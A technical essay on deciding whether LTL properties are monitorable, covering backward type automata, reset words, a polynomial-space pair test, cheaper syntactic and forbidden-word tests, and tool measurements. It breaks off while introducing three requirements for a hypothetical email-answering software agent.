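The monitor construction reads a run forwards and stores sets of NBA states, because one finite word can lead to many states. Reading the word backwards makes these sets unnecessary. Everything that matters about the rest of the run then fits into one list of subformulas, and an algorithm can decide monitorability by comparing two such lists at a time. If the argument below is correct, this takes polynomial memory, so monitorability for LTL is PSPACE-complete and the published claim of EXPSPACE-hardness is false.

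The parts of the argument are published, but a brief literature search found no publication that combines them into a test for monitorability, and the combined argument has not been peer reviewed. It also covers only formulas with future operators.

### How a letter changes the type of a future

Let φ be an LTL formula with m distinct subformulas, including φ itself. The type of an infinite word α is the set of subformulas of φ that are true at the start of α. There are at most 2ᵐ types. Some sets of subformulas are not types, because no infinite word makes exactly those subformulas true. For example, no word makes p true and F p false.

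If we put a letter a in front of α, the type of the new word aα depends only on a and the type of α. We can compute it by starting with the shortest subformulas:

- p is true at the start of aα if a contains p.
- The truth values of ¬ψ and ψ ∨ χ follow from those of ψ and χ at the start of aα.
- Xψ is true at the start of aα if ψ is true at the start of α.
- ψ U χ is true at the start of aα if χ is true there, or if ψ is true there and ψ U χ is true at the start of α.

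Each letter therefore acts on the types as a fixed function. A finite word u acts by applying its letters' functions in order from last to first.

The types are the nodes of Bauer's tableau that some infinite word satisfies. Bauer's algorithm follows the nodes forwards, and a node can have several successors. A node and a letter together determine a single predecessor.

Preugschat and Wilke write out this backward automaton in *Effective Characterizations of Simple Fragments of Temporal Logic Using Carton–Michel Automata* (2013) and call the construction folklore. They use it to decide whether a formula has an equivalent that uses a smaller set of temporal operators, for instance one without U.

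The construction would not work with operators that refer to the past. Whether "previously p" holds at the start of α depends on the letter before α, so α alone would no longer have a type.

### One word for all prefixes

The next step uses the theorem of Diekert and colleagues that an ω-regular property is monitorable exactly when it has a deciding word, meaning a word w such that xw is decided for every finite word x.

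The construction that extracts a deciding word from a DBA also proves the theorem in general. It needs only a finite deterministic machine in which every undecided state can reach a decided one. For a monitorable ω-regular property, the monitor that reports every verdict as early as possible is such a machine.

This proof replaces "for every u there is a v" with "there is one w that works for every x", an exchange that invalidated several of the proofs discussed earlier. It is valid here because the monitor has finitely many states, so the construction ends. It can fail for properties that no finite automaton accepts. For example, take the property that a run starts with n copies of a followed by b, for some n ≥ 1, and later contains n copies of c in a row. Every prefix has a decided extension, but a word with fewer than n letters cannot decide the prefix aⁿb, so no single word works for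 every n.

The prefix xw is decided exactly when all its infinite continuations get the same verdict. So w is a deciding word exactly when, for every finite word x and any two infinite futures wα and wβ, the words xwα and xwβ either both satisfy φ or both violate it.

### Reset words

Two types s and t are indistinguishable if, for every finite word x, putting x in front turns either both of them or neither of them into a type that contains φ. Indistinguishable types remain indistinguishable when we put a letter a in front of both, because any prefix x that distinguished the results would give a prefix xa that distinguished s and t. We can therefore merge indistinguishable types into one state, and every letter still leads from each state to exactly one state. Preugschat and Wilke merge states by the same relation, which they call the left congruence.

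The result is a deterministic finite automaton that reads words backwards. Every type belongs to some infinite word, so w is a deciding word exactly when reading w backwards takes every state of the automaton to the same state.

Automata theory calls such a word a reset word, and an automaton that has one is synchronizing. A standard example has four states in a ring. The letter b leads from each state to the next, while a leads from state 4 to state 1 and leaves the other states unchanged. The word abbbabbba leads from every state to state 1. Its first a reduces the four possible states to three. Each bbb then takes one of the remaining states to state 4 and another to state 1, and the a that follows merges the two.

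Szykuła (2026), in *Synchronizing Automata*, a survey of open problems, recalls the classical criterion that an automaton has a reset word exactly when every pair of states can be merged, meaning that some word leads from both to the same state. A reset word merges every pair, which proves one direction. Conversely, if every pair can be merged, we can build a reset word by joining merging words. We start with all n states and read a word that merges two of them, which leaves at most n − 1 possible states. Merged states never separate again, because the automaton is deterministic, so we can repeat this step with two of the remaining states until only one is left.

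Applied to the automaton of types, the criterion gives the pair test:

φ is monitorable exactly when, for any two infinite words α and β, there is a finite word v such that no prefix x tells vα and vβ apart.

The word v may depend on α and β. The criterion for reset words guarantees that the separate words for all the pairs combine into one deciding word.

### The test on some small formulas

For F p, the relevant subformulas are p and F p, and there are three types. The table gives the new type after we put a letter in front:

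| Type | True subformulas | After {p} | After ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| now | p, F p | now | later |
| later | F p | now | later |
| never | none | now | never |

The letter {p} leads from all three types to "now", so it merges every pair at once. F p is therefore monitorable, and {p} is a deciding word. The types "now" and "later" are indistinguishable from the start, because F p is true for both and stays true whatever prefix comes before them.

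GF p has five types, the same ones that Bauer's tableau gave for GF b:

| Type | p in the future | True subformulas | After {p} | After ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | now and infinitely often | p, F p, GF p | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | not now, but infinitely often | F p, GF p | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | now, but finitely often | p, F p | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | later, but finitely often | F p | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | never | none | 3 | 5 |

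Types 1 and 2 are indistinguishable, and so are types 3, 4 and 5. This leaves two states, and both letters lead from each state back to itself. No word can merge them, so GF p is not monitorable.

The prefix x matters for the formula a ∧ X GF b. Let α contain b infinitely often and let β never contain b. For every finite word v, the run {a}vα satisfies the formula and {a}vβ violates it. No finite continuation of {a} therefore settles whether the formula holds, so the formula is not monitorable, even though ∅ is a bad prefix.

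The repaired version of Havelund and Peled's example shows how a single word can handle prefixes that call for different verdicts:

(¬p U (r ∧ ¬p ∧ F q)) ∨ (¬r U (p ∧ ¬r ∧ G q)).

Here {r}{q} is a deciding word. If neither p nor r has occurred yet, or if r occurred first, the q makes the prefix good. If p occurred first, the letter {r}, which lacks q, makes the prefix bad. If p and r first occurred together, the prefix was already bad.

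### Checking all pairs in polynomial memory

An algorithm can apply the pair test without writing down the automaton:

1. Go through all pairs (s, t) of sets of subformulas. Skip a pair unless both sets are types.
2. For each remaining pair, go through all pairs (s′, t′) and check whether some word v leads from s to s′ and from t to t′.
3. If it does, check whether some word x leads from s′ and t′ to two types of which exactly one contains φ. If no such x exists, s′ and t′ are indistinguishable, so v merges s and t. Continue with the next pair in step 1.
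4. If step 2 finds no suitable pair (s′, t′), report that φ is not monitorable. If every pair in step 1 has a word that merges it, report that φ is monitorable.

The algorithm checks whether a set s is a type by testing whether some infinite word satisfies every formula in s and violates every other subformula of φ. This is an LTL satisfiability problem, which can be decided in polynomial memory. Only step 1 needs the test, since putting letters in front of an infinite word always gives another infinite word.

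Skipping the test could change the answer. For example, F(p ∧ ¬p) is monitorable because no run satisfies it. But if a set contains this formula, the rule for U keeps the formula there after every letter, as though it could still be fulfilled later. An algorithm that accepted such a set as a type could never merge it with a real type, and would wrongly report that the formula is not monitorable.

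Steps 2 and 3 check whether one pair can reach another in a graph with at most 2²ᵐ pairs. Each pair takes 2m bits and a shortest path visits no pair twice, so Savitch's method can decide this in memory polynomial in m. The whole algorithm runs in PSPACE, though it can still take exponential time. For m = 40, a pair takes 80 bits, whereas a set of types can take 2⁴⁰ bits, or 128 gibibytes.

Szykuła notes that deciding whether an explicitly given automaton has a reset word is complete for NL, the class of problems that a guessing algorithm can solve with memory logarithmic in the input length. The automaton of types has exponentially many states, so the logarithm of its size is polynomial. Preugschat and Wilke get PSPACE algorithms for most of their own problems in the same way. They run a logarithmic-memory test on the exponential automaton and generate its states only as needed.

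For the block formulas, reading backward requires far less memory than reading forward. When n = 20, the formula has fewer than a thousand distinct subformulas and therefore fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ types, while the full monitor, which reads forward, needs at least 2^1,048,576 states to remember which blocks have appeared. In the backward direction, the block after the & comes first, so it is enough to remember that block and compare the earlier ones with it.

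The pair test also works for an NBA with n states, if we define the type of α as the set of states from which the NBA accepts α. Such a type takes n bits, and prepending a letter to α again changes the type by a fixed function. This gives a second proof that monitorability for NBAs is in PSPACE. If we first translated an LTL formula into an NBA, however, the test could need exponential space, because the NBA can have exponentially many states and a type takes one bit per state.

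### The length of a deciding word

The proof that uses the monitor gives a deciding word of at most k² letters, where k is the number of undecided states. Both k and this bound can be doubly exponential in the length of an LTL formula, but merging types gives a much smaller bound.

Let N be the number of types. *Synchronizing Times for k-sets in Automata* (2020) observes that a shortest word that merges a pair never repeats a pair along the way, so it has at most N(N − 1)/2 letters. At most N − 1 merges are needed, and together they use fewer than N³/2 letters. Since N is at most 2ᵐ, every monitorable formula has a deciding word with fewer than 2³ᵐ⁻¹ letters, a single-exponential bound.

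Better general bounds on reset words have improved only the constant factor. The bound (n³ − n)/6 − 1 for automata with n ≥ 4 states was the best known for 33 years, and Szykuła reports a current record of about 0.1654n³. Černý conjectured that (n − 1)² letters are always enough, and the problem is still open. If he is right, the bound for deciding words falls below 2²ᵐ. *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds* (2025) describes Černý's family of automata, whose shortest reset words have exactly (n − 1)² letters, so no general bound can be smaller. The ring with four states belongs to this family.

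Some formulas do need deciding words of exponential length. Let n propositions encode a number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 in each letter, and consider

F(zero ∧ (increment U full)).

Here "zero" means that the current number is 0, "full" means that it is 2ⁿ − 1, and "increment" means that the next number is one larger than the current one. All three have formulas of length polynomial in n. A run satisfies the whole formula if it somewhere counts from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 without a mistake. No prefix is bad, because the count can always start later. A prefix is good only if it contains the whole count. The shortest deciding word therefore has 2ⁿ letters, which is more than a million for n = 20.

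The pair test needs to store only the current pair, not this word. If it guesses letters instead of using Savitch's method, it also stores a counter.

### Why liveness is harder

Liveness has a similar characterization in terms of types. A finite word u is a bad prefix exactly when reading it backwards leads from every type to one that does not contain φ. To show that φ is not live, we therefore need one word that sends every type into the set of types without φ, but they need not all end up at the same type.

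For explicitly given automata, this problem is much harder than finding a reset word. Berlinkov, Ferens and Szykuła (2017), in *Complexity of Preimage Problems for Deterministic Finite Automata*, prove that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some word sends all states of an automaton into a given set. They reduce from deciding whether several deterministic automata accept a common finite word. Their construction joins these automata into one and adds a letter that sends each state to the initial state of one of the parts, so that every initial state is reached. The given set contains the accepting states, so after the new letter, a word sends all states into the set exactly when all the original automata accept it.

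| Question about φ | What a word must do to the types | Automaton given explicitly | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it monitorable? | merge them all | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete, by the pair test |
| Does it have a bad prefix? | send them all into a given set | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

The algorithm can handle pairs one after another because no later letter can separate two states that have merged. Comparing pairs does not work for the second question, because a state that has entered the given set may leave it again while the algorithm deals with another state.

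An example with three kinds of futures shows the difference. In the first kind, p occurs infinitely often; in the second, q does but p does not; in the third, neither does. The first letter of a run selects a kind. Any letter with p selects the first, {q} the second and ∅ the third. The run satisfies the property exactly when its future is of the selected kind. For any two futures, some first letter selects neither of their kinds, so putting that letter before either future gives a run that violates the property. Yet the property is live, because every finite word can continue with a future of the kind that its first letter selects.

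A formula is weakly monitorable exactly when it has a decided prefix, and deciding whether it has one is EXPSPACE-complete. Surprisingly, then, the weaker property is harder to decide. A decided prefix only has to fix the verdict for runs that start with it, so its continuations may still be distinguishable after a different start. A deciding word has to do so after every start, and this stronger requirement allows the algorithm to compare pairs of futures.

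Liveness is also easier to decide for formulas known to be monitorable. Berlinkov and colleagues show that, in an automaton with a reset word, some word sends all states into a given set exactly when the set contains a state that every state can reach. If a reset word w leads to a state c, then w followed by a word that leads from c to that reachable state sends all states into the set. On the automaton of types, this check takes polynomial memory. A proof that liveness is EXPSPACE-hard therefore cannot use monitorable formulas alone, and the formulas of Diekert and colleagues are non-monitorable for every non-empty input.

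## Cheaper tests that settle part of the question

The pair test needs little memory but can take exponential time, so an engineer may want to try a quicker test first. Each test below can confirm that a property is monitorable, but a negative result does not show that the property is unmonitorable.

### Reading the answer off the formula

The quickest test uses only the formula's syntax. The first step is to push every negation inward until it applies directly to a proposition. For example, ¬Xψ becomes X¬ψ, and ¬Fψ becomes G¬ψ. Negating ψ U χ requires another operator, R (release), and ¬(ψ U χ) becomes ¬ψ R ¬χ. The formula ψ R χ is true if χ stays true forever, or at least up to and including some position where ψ is true.

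The formula describes a safety property if the result contains neither U nor F, and a co-safety property if it contains neither R nor G. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) calls these fragments Safety LTL and Co-Safety LTL. Sistla published a syntactic characterization of safety formulas in 1994.

The test is correct because whenever a formula without R and G is true at some position of a run, a finite stretch of letters from that position is enough to guarantee it. For a proposition or its negation, the current letter is enough. For ψ ∧ χ, the longer of the two stretches is enough. For ψ U χ, χ holds at one position and ψ has to hold at only finitely many earlier ones, so one of their stretches reaches furthest and covers the rest. When the formula is true at the start of the run, this stretch is a good prefix. The argument fails for Gψ because ψ has to hold at infinitely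 many positions, and there may be no furthest stretch. The safety case follows by negation.

Some requirements mix the two fragments. Falcone and colleagues discuss G p ∨ F q, which requires that p always holds or q eventually does. It is monitorable because G p is a safety property, F q is a co-safety property, and Boolean operations preserve monitorability. The disjunction itself is in neither fragment. A run on which p always holds and q never does satisfies it without having a good prefix, and a run on which neither ever holds violates it without having a bad prefix.

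If v is a deciding word for φ and w is one for ψ, then vw is a deciding word for every Boolean combination of φ and ψ.

Temporal operators do not preserve monitorability in this way. For example, applying G to the monitorable formula F q gives GF q, which is not monitorable. The test therefore accepts a Boolean combination only if each part lies entirely within one fragment.

The documentation of the software library Spot gives a rough idea of how often Boolean combinations are enough. It sorts 200 random formulas over two propositions by the properties they describe, regardless of how they are written. Of these, 149 describe safety or co-safety properties, and another 11 describe Boolean combinations of them. Some of the remaining 40 may still be monitorable. The proportions may differ for real requirements, since these formulas are random.

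The syntactic test can also fail on a simple property because of how its formula is written. The formula G((p U q) ∨ G p) has a U inside a G, but it means only that p or q holds at every step. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* lists it as an open question whether every LTL safety property has a formula in the safety fragment. According to Spot's documentation, every one does, but finding that formula is difficult.

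### Comparing a property with its closure

A semantic test avoids this problem because it examines the property itself. The closure of a property is the set of runs that have no bad prefix. It contains every run that satisfies the property, and the property is a safety property exactly when the closure contains no other runs. Sistla's algorithm, described earlier, therefore searches for a run that is in the closure but violates the formula.

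For p U q, the algorithm finds the run where p always holds and q never does. This run violates the formula but has no bad prefix, because every finite prefix can still be continued with q. For G((p U q) ∨ G p), no such run exists, since any violation includes a letter with neither p nor q, and the prefix ending in that letter is bad. To test for co-safety, we apply the same algorithm to the negated formula.

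Deciding whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete. Hardness follows by reduction from LTL unsatisfiability. For any formula ψ and a proposition q that does not occur in it, ψ ∧ GF q is a safety property exactly when ψ is unsatisfiable. If ψ is unsatisfiable, so is ψ ∧ GF q, which makes it a safety property. If some run satisfies ψ, removing every q from it gives a run that still satisfies ψ but violates ψ ∧ GF q. This run has no bad prefix, because any prefix can be continued with the rest of the run and q added infinitely often, so ψ ∧ GF q is not a safety property.

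The semantic test is therefore no easier in the worst case than the pair test, which also runs in polynomial space. It is much easier for a deterministic automaton. After deleting the unreachable states and the states that accept nothing, we look for a cycle of non-accepting states, which takes linear time. The property is a safety property exactly when there is no such cycle. In the three-state request automaton from Falcone and colleagues, the waiting state is non-accepting and has a loop, so the property is not a safety property, although it is monitorable.

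Monitorability is PSPACE-hard, so unless every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time algorithm (P = PSPACE), any polynomial-time test that never wrongly accepts an LTL formula misses infinitely many monitorable ones. If it missed only finitely many, we could add them to the program as a list and get a complete polynomial-time test. Adding special cases to a syntactic test therefore does not get around this limit.

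### Intentionally safe formulas

A safety formula can be written so awkwardly that a simple monitor reports its violations late. Kupferman and Vardi introduced intentionally safe formulas to exclude such cases. In *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) extend the notion to co-safety and study how hard these formulas are to recognize.

The definition evaluates a formula on a finite word without assuming anything about later letters. Xψ counts as true only if the word has a next letter and ψ counts as true there. ψ R χ counts as true only if ψ becomes true within the word and χ holds up to and including that position. Gψ therefore never counts as true. A word is an informative model of φ if φ counts as true at its start.

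A co-safety formula is intentionally co-safe if all its good prefixes are informative models of it. A safety formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative models of its negation. For example, F p is intentionally co-safe, but the equivalent formula F(p ∧ (X q ∨ X ¬q)) is not. The word {p} is a good prefix of both, since q must be either true or false at the next step. But {p} is not an informative model of the second formula, because it has no next letter on which to evaluate X q or X ¬q.

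For intentionally safe and co-safe formulas, a monitor can evaluate the formula directly on the events so far, in time proportional to the number of events times the length of the formula. This avoids building an automaton, which can be doubly exponential in size. However, if the monitor repeats the whole evaluation after every event, each event takes longer to process than the one before.

Kupferman and Vardi showed that exponential space is enough to recognize intentionally safe formulas in full LTL. Brunello and colleagues reduced this to polynomial space for formulas of the form Gψ or Fψ, where ψ uses only operators that refer to the past, such as Y ("at the previous step"). Every LTL safety property can be written as Gψ, and every co-safety property as Fψ.

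For Fψ, their algorithm uses a deterministic automaton that accepts the informative models and has at most exponentially many states. The algorithm searches for a reachable non-accepting state from which every infinite path eventually visits an accepting state. A word that leads to such a state is a good prefix but not an informative model, so the formula is not intentionally co-safe. For F(Y p), the algorithm finds such a state after the word {p}. Y p will be true at the next step whatever happens, but the word ends before that step. The algorithm generates states as needed, so it never has to store the whole automaton.

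On finite traces, where a run may end after any event, every formula of these two forms passes automatically. For example, {p} is not a good prefix of F(Y p), because the run could stop there and violate the formula. More generally, a good prefix of Fψ must satisfy Fψ even if nothing follows, so ψ already holds somewhere in it.

Knowing the class of a formula also saves work on finite traces, according to *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026). If a trace violates a safety formula now, every continuation will too, so the monitor does not need to check whether later events could make the formula true. Likewise, a co-safety formula that is true now stays true.

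None of this makes monitorability easier to decide. A formula Gψ or Fψ with only past operators in ψ is monitorable because of its form, whether or not it is intentionally safe or co-safe. Checking for those properties shows only whether direct evaluation reports every verdict as early as possible. In full LTL, the known algorithm for this check uses more memory than Sistla's test for safety. Rewriting a safety formula from full LTL as Gψ must also sometimes make it exponentially longer, because the automaton for the original formula can have doubly exponential size, while the one for Gψ has at most exponential size.

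### A monitorable property that these tests miss

Some monitorable properties are not Boolean combinations of safety properties, however we write them. Consider

G((r → F q) ∧ ¬(r ∧ X r)).

One example property requires every request r to eventually get an answer q and forbids requests at two successive steps. It is monitorable because appending {r}{r} to any prefix violates it.

Now suppose the property were a Boolean combination of safety properties S₁, …, Sₖ. Among all finite words without two successive r's, choose one, u, that is a bad prefix for as many of these safety properties as possible. Any run that continues u without two successive r's violates exactly those properties. If it violated another, it would have a longer prefix that was bad for more of them than u is, contradicting the choice of u. All such runs therefore agree on every Sᵢ, and hence on the whole formula. But continuing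 u with {q} forever satisfies the formula, and continuing it with ∅{r} and then ∅ forever violates it. So the property is not a Boolean combination of safety properties.

This gap is easy to overlook. Bauer reports that Falcone and colleagues first concluded that the monitorable properties were exactly the Boolean combinations of safety properties, but later corrected this claim. Their request automaton, which forbids a second request before the first is answered, is a counterexample of the same kind.

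### Looking for a forbidden word

Another test, suggested by the word {r}{r}, is to look for a forbidden word, which is a finite word f such that every run containing f violates the property. If one exists, it is also a deciding word, so the property is monitorable. The same is true if every run containing f satisfies the property. Diekert and colleagues note that, in both cases, a monitor only has to search the run for f. The monitor needs |f| + 2 states, including one for a verdict it can never reach, and standard string-search algorithms build it in linear time.

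Many requirements contain an obvious candidate. If one conjunct of the formula is Gψ, where ψ uses only propositions, Boolean operators and X, then any finite word that makes ψ false is forbidden. In the request formula, the conjunct G ¬(r ∧ X r) gives the forbidden word {r}{r}. To check any other candidate f, we can test whether some run satisfies the formula and contains f, which is a single LTL satisfiability problem.

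Checking whether any forbidden word exists is harder. An ω-regular property has one exactly when every finite word can be extended to a bad prefix, by the same argument that gives a deciding word. For LTL, this check is PSPACE-hard, because satisfiability reduces to it. If ψ is satisfiable, Fψ has no forbidden word, since ψ can always become true later, and if ψ is unsatisfiable, even the empty word is forbidden.

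Polynomial memory is also enough if we read the future backwards, as in the pair test. Call a type dead if no prefix in front of it can make the formula true. A dead type stays dead whatever letter we put in front of it, so we can take the types one at a time and look for a word that leads each one to a dead type. These words then combine into one forbidden word. An exhaustive search is therefore about as hard as the pair test in the worst case, and the practical advantage comes from guessing a good candidate.

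The table shows which tests confirm that a formula is monitorable. All five formulas are, but every test misses at least one of them:

| Formula | Syntactic test | Safety or co-safety check | Word that always gives the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X p | yes | yes | none |
| G p ∨ F q | yes | no | {q}, satisfied |
| G((p U q) ∨ G p) | no | yes | ∅, violated |
| G((r → F q) ∧ ¬(r ∧ X r)) | no | no | {r}{r}, violated |
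| (¬p U (r ∧ ¬p ∧ F q)) ∨ (¬r U (p ∧ ¬r ∧ G q)) | no | no | none |

The last formula is Havelund and Peled's repaired example. Its deciding word {r}{q} gives a good verdict after some prefixes and a bad one after others, so it is not a forbidden word.

### How little a positive answer may mean

Consider a ticket system with the requirement

G ¬delete ∧ G(open → F close).

One example is the requirement that nobody deletes a ticket and that a closing event follows whenever a ticket is open. The letter {delete} is a forbidden word, so the requirement is monitorable. But, as with GF p ∧ G ¬bad earlier, the monitor can detect only violations of the ban on deletion. If somebody opens a ticket and nobody ever closes it, the monitor reports nothing, because any prefix without a deletion can continue with {close} forever and satisfy the requirement.

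This happens because a property and its closure always have the same bad prefixes, and the closure of the ticket requirement is G ¬delete. Bauer cites a theorem by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider that every property is the intersection of its closure and a liveness property. Here, the liveness property can be G(open → F close), the part that the monitor does not check. The safety check is more informative here than the monitorability test because it returns a run such as {open}∅∅∅…, which violates the requirement without ever causing an alarm.

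Falcone and colleagues propose a stricter definition of monitorability that would reject the ticket requirement. It requires a monitor to give different outputs for finite executions that currently satisfy the property, meaning they would satisfy it if they stopped there, and those that currently violate it. With the outputs "satisfied", "violated" and "inconclusive", only safety and co-safety properties meet this condition. G p ∨ F q fails because the output is "inconclusive" after both {p}{p} and {p}∅, although only the first currently satisfies the property. If "inconclusive" is split into "currently true" and "currently false", every ω-regular property passes.

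A forbidden word can also come from the encoding rather than the requirement, like the single unused letter that makes any property monitorable. Diekert and colleagues give the example of a language written in 7-bit ASCII, which has 33 non-printable characters. A monitor can wait for one of these characters to appear, but this does not check even the basic syntax of the text.

This can easily happen by accident in LTL. Suppose that exactly one of the events a and b occurs at each step, and an engineer writes this into the formula:

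G(a ↔ ¬b) ∧ GF a.

The formula is monitorable because the letter ∅, in which neither event occurs, violates it. But the system never produces this letter, so the monitor never reports anything. Writing the condition as an assumption, G(a ↔ ¬b) → GF a, does not help, because ∅ then makes the formula true and so is still a deciding word.

It is better to leave the condition out of the formula and remove the impossible letters from the alphabet. The pair test then uses only {a} and {b} in the two futures, the word that merges them and the prefixes that could distinguish them. With this alphabet, the test correctly classifies GF a as non-monitorable.

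## What the check costs in practice

The block formulas show that a fairly short formula can have an enormous monitor, but Kupferman and Vardi designed them to be hard. For requirements that engineers wrote for real systems, researchers have measured monitors with at most six states and checks that take a fraction of a second.

### Measurements on 97 requirements

Most of these measurements use the same formulas. In the late 1990s, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett collected specifications of concurrent and reactive systems and sorted them into patterns, such as precedence (a Q must come before every P) and response (a Q must follow every P). When Bauer and colleagues used the online collection, it held 447 specifications, 108 of them labelled as LTL. Eleven of these were incomplete or in another logic, which left the 97 formulas.

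The program LTL3 tools built the minimal monitor for each formula, and 54 of the 97 (56%) were monitorable. For the other 43, a verdict was impossible from the start. None resembled a ∧ X GF b, where a verdict is possible at first and becomes impossible later. The number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, and every monitor was smaller than the two NBAs it was built from. Almost all monitors had a size below 100, even counting transitions.

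Bauer and colleagues published sizes but no running times. Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, reran LTL3 tools on the 97 formulas, using an Intel Core i5-6600 at 3.3 GHz and a virtual machine with 4 GB of memory. For the monitorable formulas, it took around 0.1 seconds each. The monitors had these sizes:

| States in the minimal monitor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
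| Number of formulas | 43 | 20 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents Monic, a dedicated checker that is faster still. It processed all 97 formulas in 0.07 seconds, less than a millisecond per formula, using 20 MB of memory on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-6500U at 2.5 GHz.

Both programs build the monitor first, so these times don't show how fast the pair test would be. They also come from small formulas. An engineer with one requirement of this kind can ignore the worst case, but the measurements are little help in predicting how long the check would take on a specification that joins fifty of them.

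### Which verdicts remain possible

Monic's answer is more detailed than yes or no. For a monitorable formula, it also determines whether the monitor can ever report success, ever report a violation, or both. After building the monitor, it checks for each undecided state whether a good state is reachable and whether a bad state is. The 97 formulas divide as follows:

| Possible verdicts | Number of formulas |
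|---|---|
| violation only | 40 |
| success only | 6 |
| both | 9 |
| not monitorable | 42 |

So for 40 of the 55 monitorable formulas, any code that an engineer writes to handle success will never run.

The extra detail can also expose a mistake in a formula. Chen and colleagues consider a component that registers for an event (r), receives a notification (n) and unregisters (u). Suppose an engineer wants r → (¬u U n), which concerns only the first step, but writes G(r → (¬u U n)) by accident. Both formulas are monitorable, so a yes-or-no test gives the same answer for both. Monic's results show that a monitor can detect either satisfaction or violation of the intended formula, but only violation of the mistaken one.

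The same information saves memory while the system runs. A monitoring tool may create a separate copy of the monitor for every pair of component and event, and it can delete a copy as soon as that copy can no longer reach a verdict. If the engineer wrote code only for violations, the tool can also delete a copy whose only reachable verdict is success.

Monic classifies one more formula as monitorable than LTL3 tools do. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Bauer and colleagues' inspection of their monitors by hand. That explanation is doubtful, because the rerun by Mascle and colleagues again produced 43 monitors with a single state. Monic's monitor for the disputed formula has seven undecided states, all of which can reach a bad state. The two programs may have parsed the formula differently, for example by grouping its operators in another order. For a given parse, one can easily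 check Monic's answer by taking a word that leads to the bad state and testing whether any continuation satisfies the formula.

### A logic in which all 97 formulas are monitorable

Mascle and colleagues avoid the negative answers by changing the logic. In robust LTL, G p has four strengths: p always holds (G p), p holds from some point on (FG p), p holds infinitely often (GF p), and p holds at least once (F p). The monitor tracks all four and reports whether each is true, false or still open. For example, suppose a drone should always fly stably but has a shaky take-off. An ordinary monitor reports a violation and then nothing further. The robust monitor reports that G p is false and, once the drone stabilises, that F p is true.

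A formula is monitorable in this logic if every prefix has an extension that settles at least one of the four strengths. All 97 formulas are. The monitors have at most eight states, and for the 54 formulas that are also monitorable in ordinary LTL, they are on average about 1.5 times as large as the LTL monitors. Building one takes around 2.6 seconds, partly because the tool starts a new Java virtual machine each time.

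The result has limited practical use. For GF p, the first three strengths are equivalent to GF p, and the fourth is F p. The monitor can report that p has occurred once, but that is no evidence that p will keep occurring. For the request property, the fourth strength is F(request → F answer), which becomes true at the first step without a request, even if every earlier request is still unanswered.

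The answer also depends on how the formula is written. Negation in robust LTL uses only the first strength, so all four strengths of ¬GF p are the same, and a monitor can never reach a verdict. FG ¬p is equivalent in ordinary LTL, but its fourth strength in robust LTL is F ¬p, which becomes true at the first letter without p.

### What the newer measurements time

An arXiv search found no timings from 2025 or 2026 for the monitorability test. Newer work measures the monitoring itself, particularly an alternative to automata called progression. After each letter, progression rewrites the formula into the condition the rest of the run must meet. For p U q, the letter {q} leaves "true", ∅ leaves "false", and {p} leaves p U q. The monitor then tests whether the remaining formula and its negation are each satisfiable. If either is unsatisfiable, the verdict is final.

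*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* compares the two methods on several data sets, including event logs from real business processes. Progression handled 18% more benchmarks than automata, because building the automaton timed out on large formulas. Such formulas are typical of business processes, where a specification is often a long conjunction of constraints. Where both methods succeeded, automata were about twice as fast. Running both in parallel handled about 30% more benchmarks than automata alone.

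Progression postpones the computation until runtime, but an engineer can't use it to determine before deployment whether a property can be monitored. It follows only the actual run, and its two satisfiability tests can show that a prefix is undecided, but not whether a verdict is still possible. For GF p, the remaining formula is equivalent to GF p after every letter, so it is clear that no verdict will ever come. In general, establishing this requires exploring every formula that can remain after some prefix, which amounts to building the monitor.

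These experiments use finite traces, on which the paper calls every formula monitorable, but in a weaker sense. After each letter, the monitor reports whether the trace would satisfy the formula if it stopped there, and this report can keep changing until the trace ends. For example, GF p on a finite trace requires only that p holds at the last step.

A negative answer is more useful with a reason. *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025) reports that MonPoly, a monitoring tool that also supports data and real-time constraints, sometimes rejects a specification as not monitorable, and that it is hard to find out why. For plain LTL, the search for a trap can supply the reason by returning a shortest word that leads to the trap. For a ∧ X GF b, that word is the single letter {a}.

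### A monitor for violations only

Spot, the library mentioned earlier, has a monitor option. According to Spot's *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, it carries out only the half of the monitor construction that tracks the state sets for the formula, and omits the half for its negation. The finished monitor has no verdict states. It reports a violation when it has no edge for the next letter, and it never reports success.

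The documentation uses the formula

G(press → (red U green)),

which says that after someone presses a button, the red light stays on until the green light comes on. Spot's monitor has two states, one for "nothing pending" and one for "waiting for green". It reports a violation if both lights are off when someone presses the button, or if red goes off before green comes on. It reports nothing if red stays on forever. The monitor therefore checks G(press → (red W green)), where W is the weak until: red W green also holds if red stays on forever and green never comes.

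Such a monitor is not enough by itself to decide monitorability. Spot builds the same monitor for F done, which is monitorable, and GF p, which is not. Neither formula has a bad prefix, so the monitor is a single state that loops on every letter. Telling them apart also requires a monitor for the negated formula and, as in Havelund and Peled's method, a search for a word after which neither monitor can get stuck.

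Sometimes one monitor is enough to show that a formula is monitorable. If the monitor can get stuck from each of its states, every prefix has a bad extension. The traffic-light formula passes this test because the letter {press}, in which both lights are off, leaves the monitor stuck from either state.

The documentation uses "monitorable" to mean "safety property". The traffic-light formula is not monitorable in that sense, because the run on which red stays on forever violates it but has no bad prefix.

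### Three requirements on a software agent

Suppose a software agent answers customers by email and manages support tickets. Its operator wants three guarantees:

- The agent sends nothing before a human has approved it: ¬send W approve.
- Every opened ticket is eventually closed: G(open → F close).
- From some point on, the agent stays idle: FG idle.

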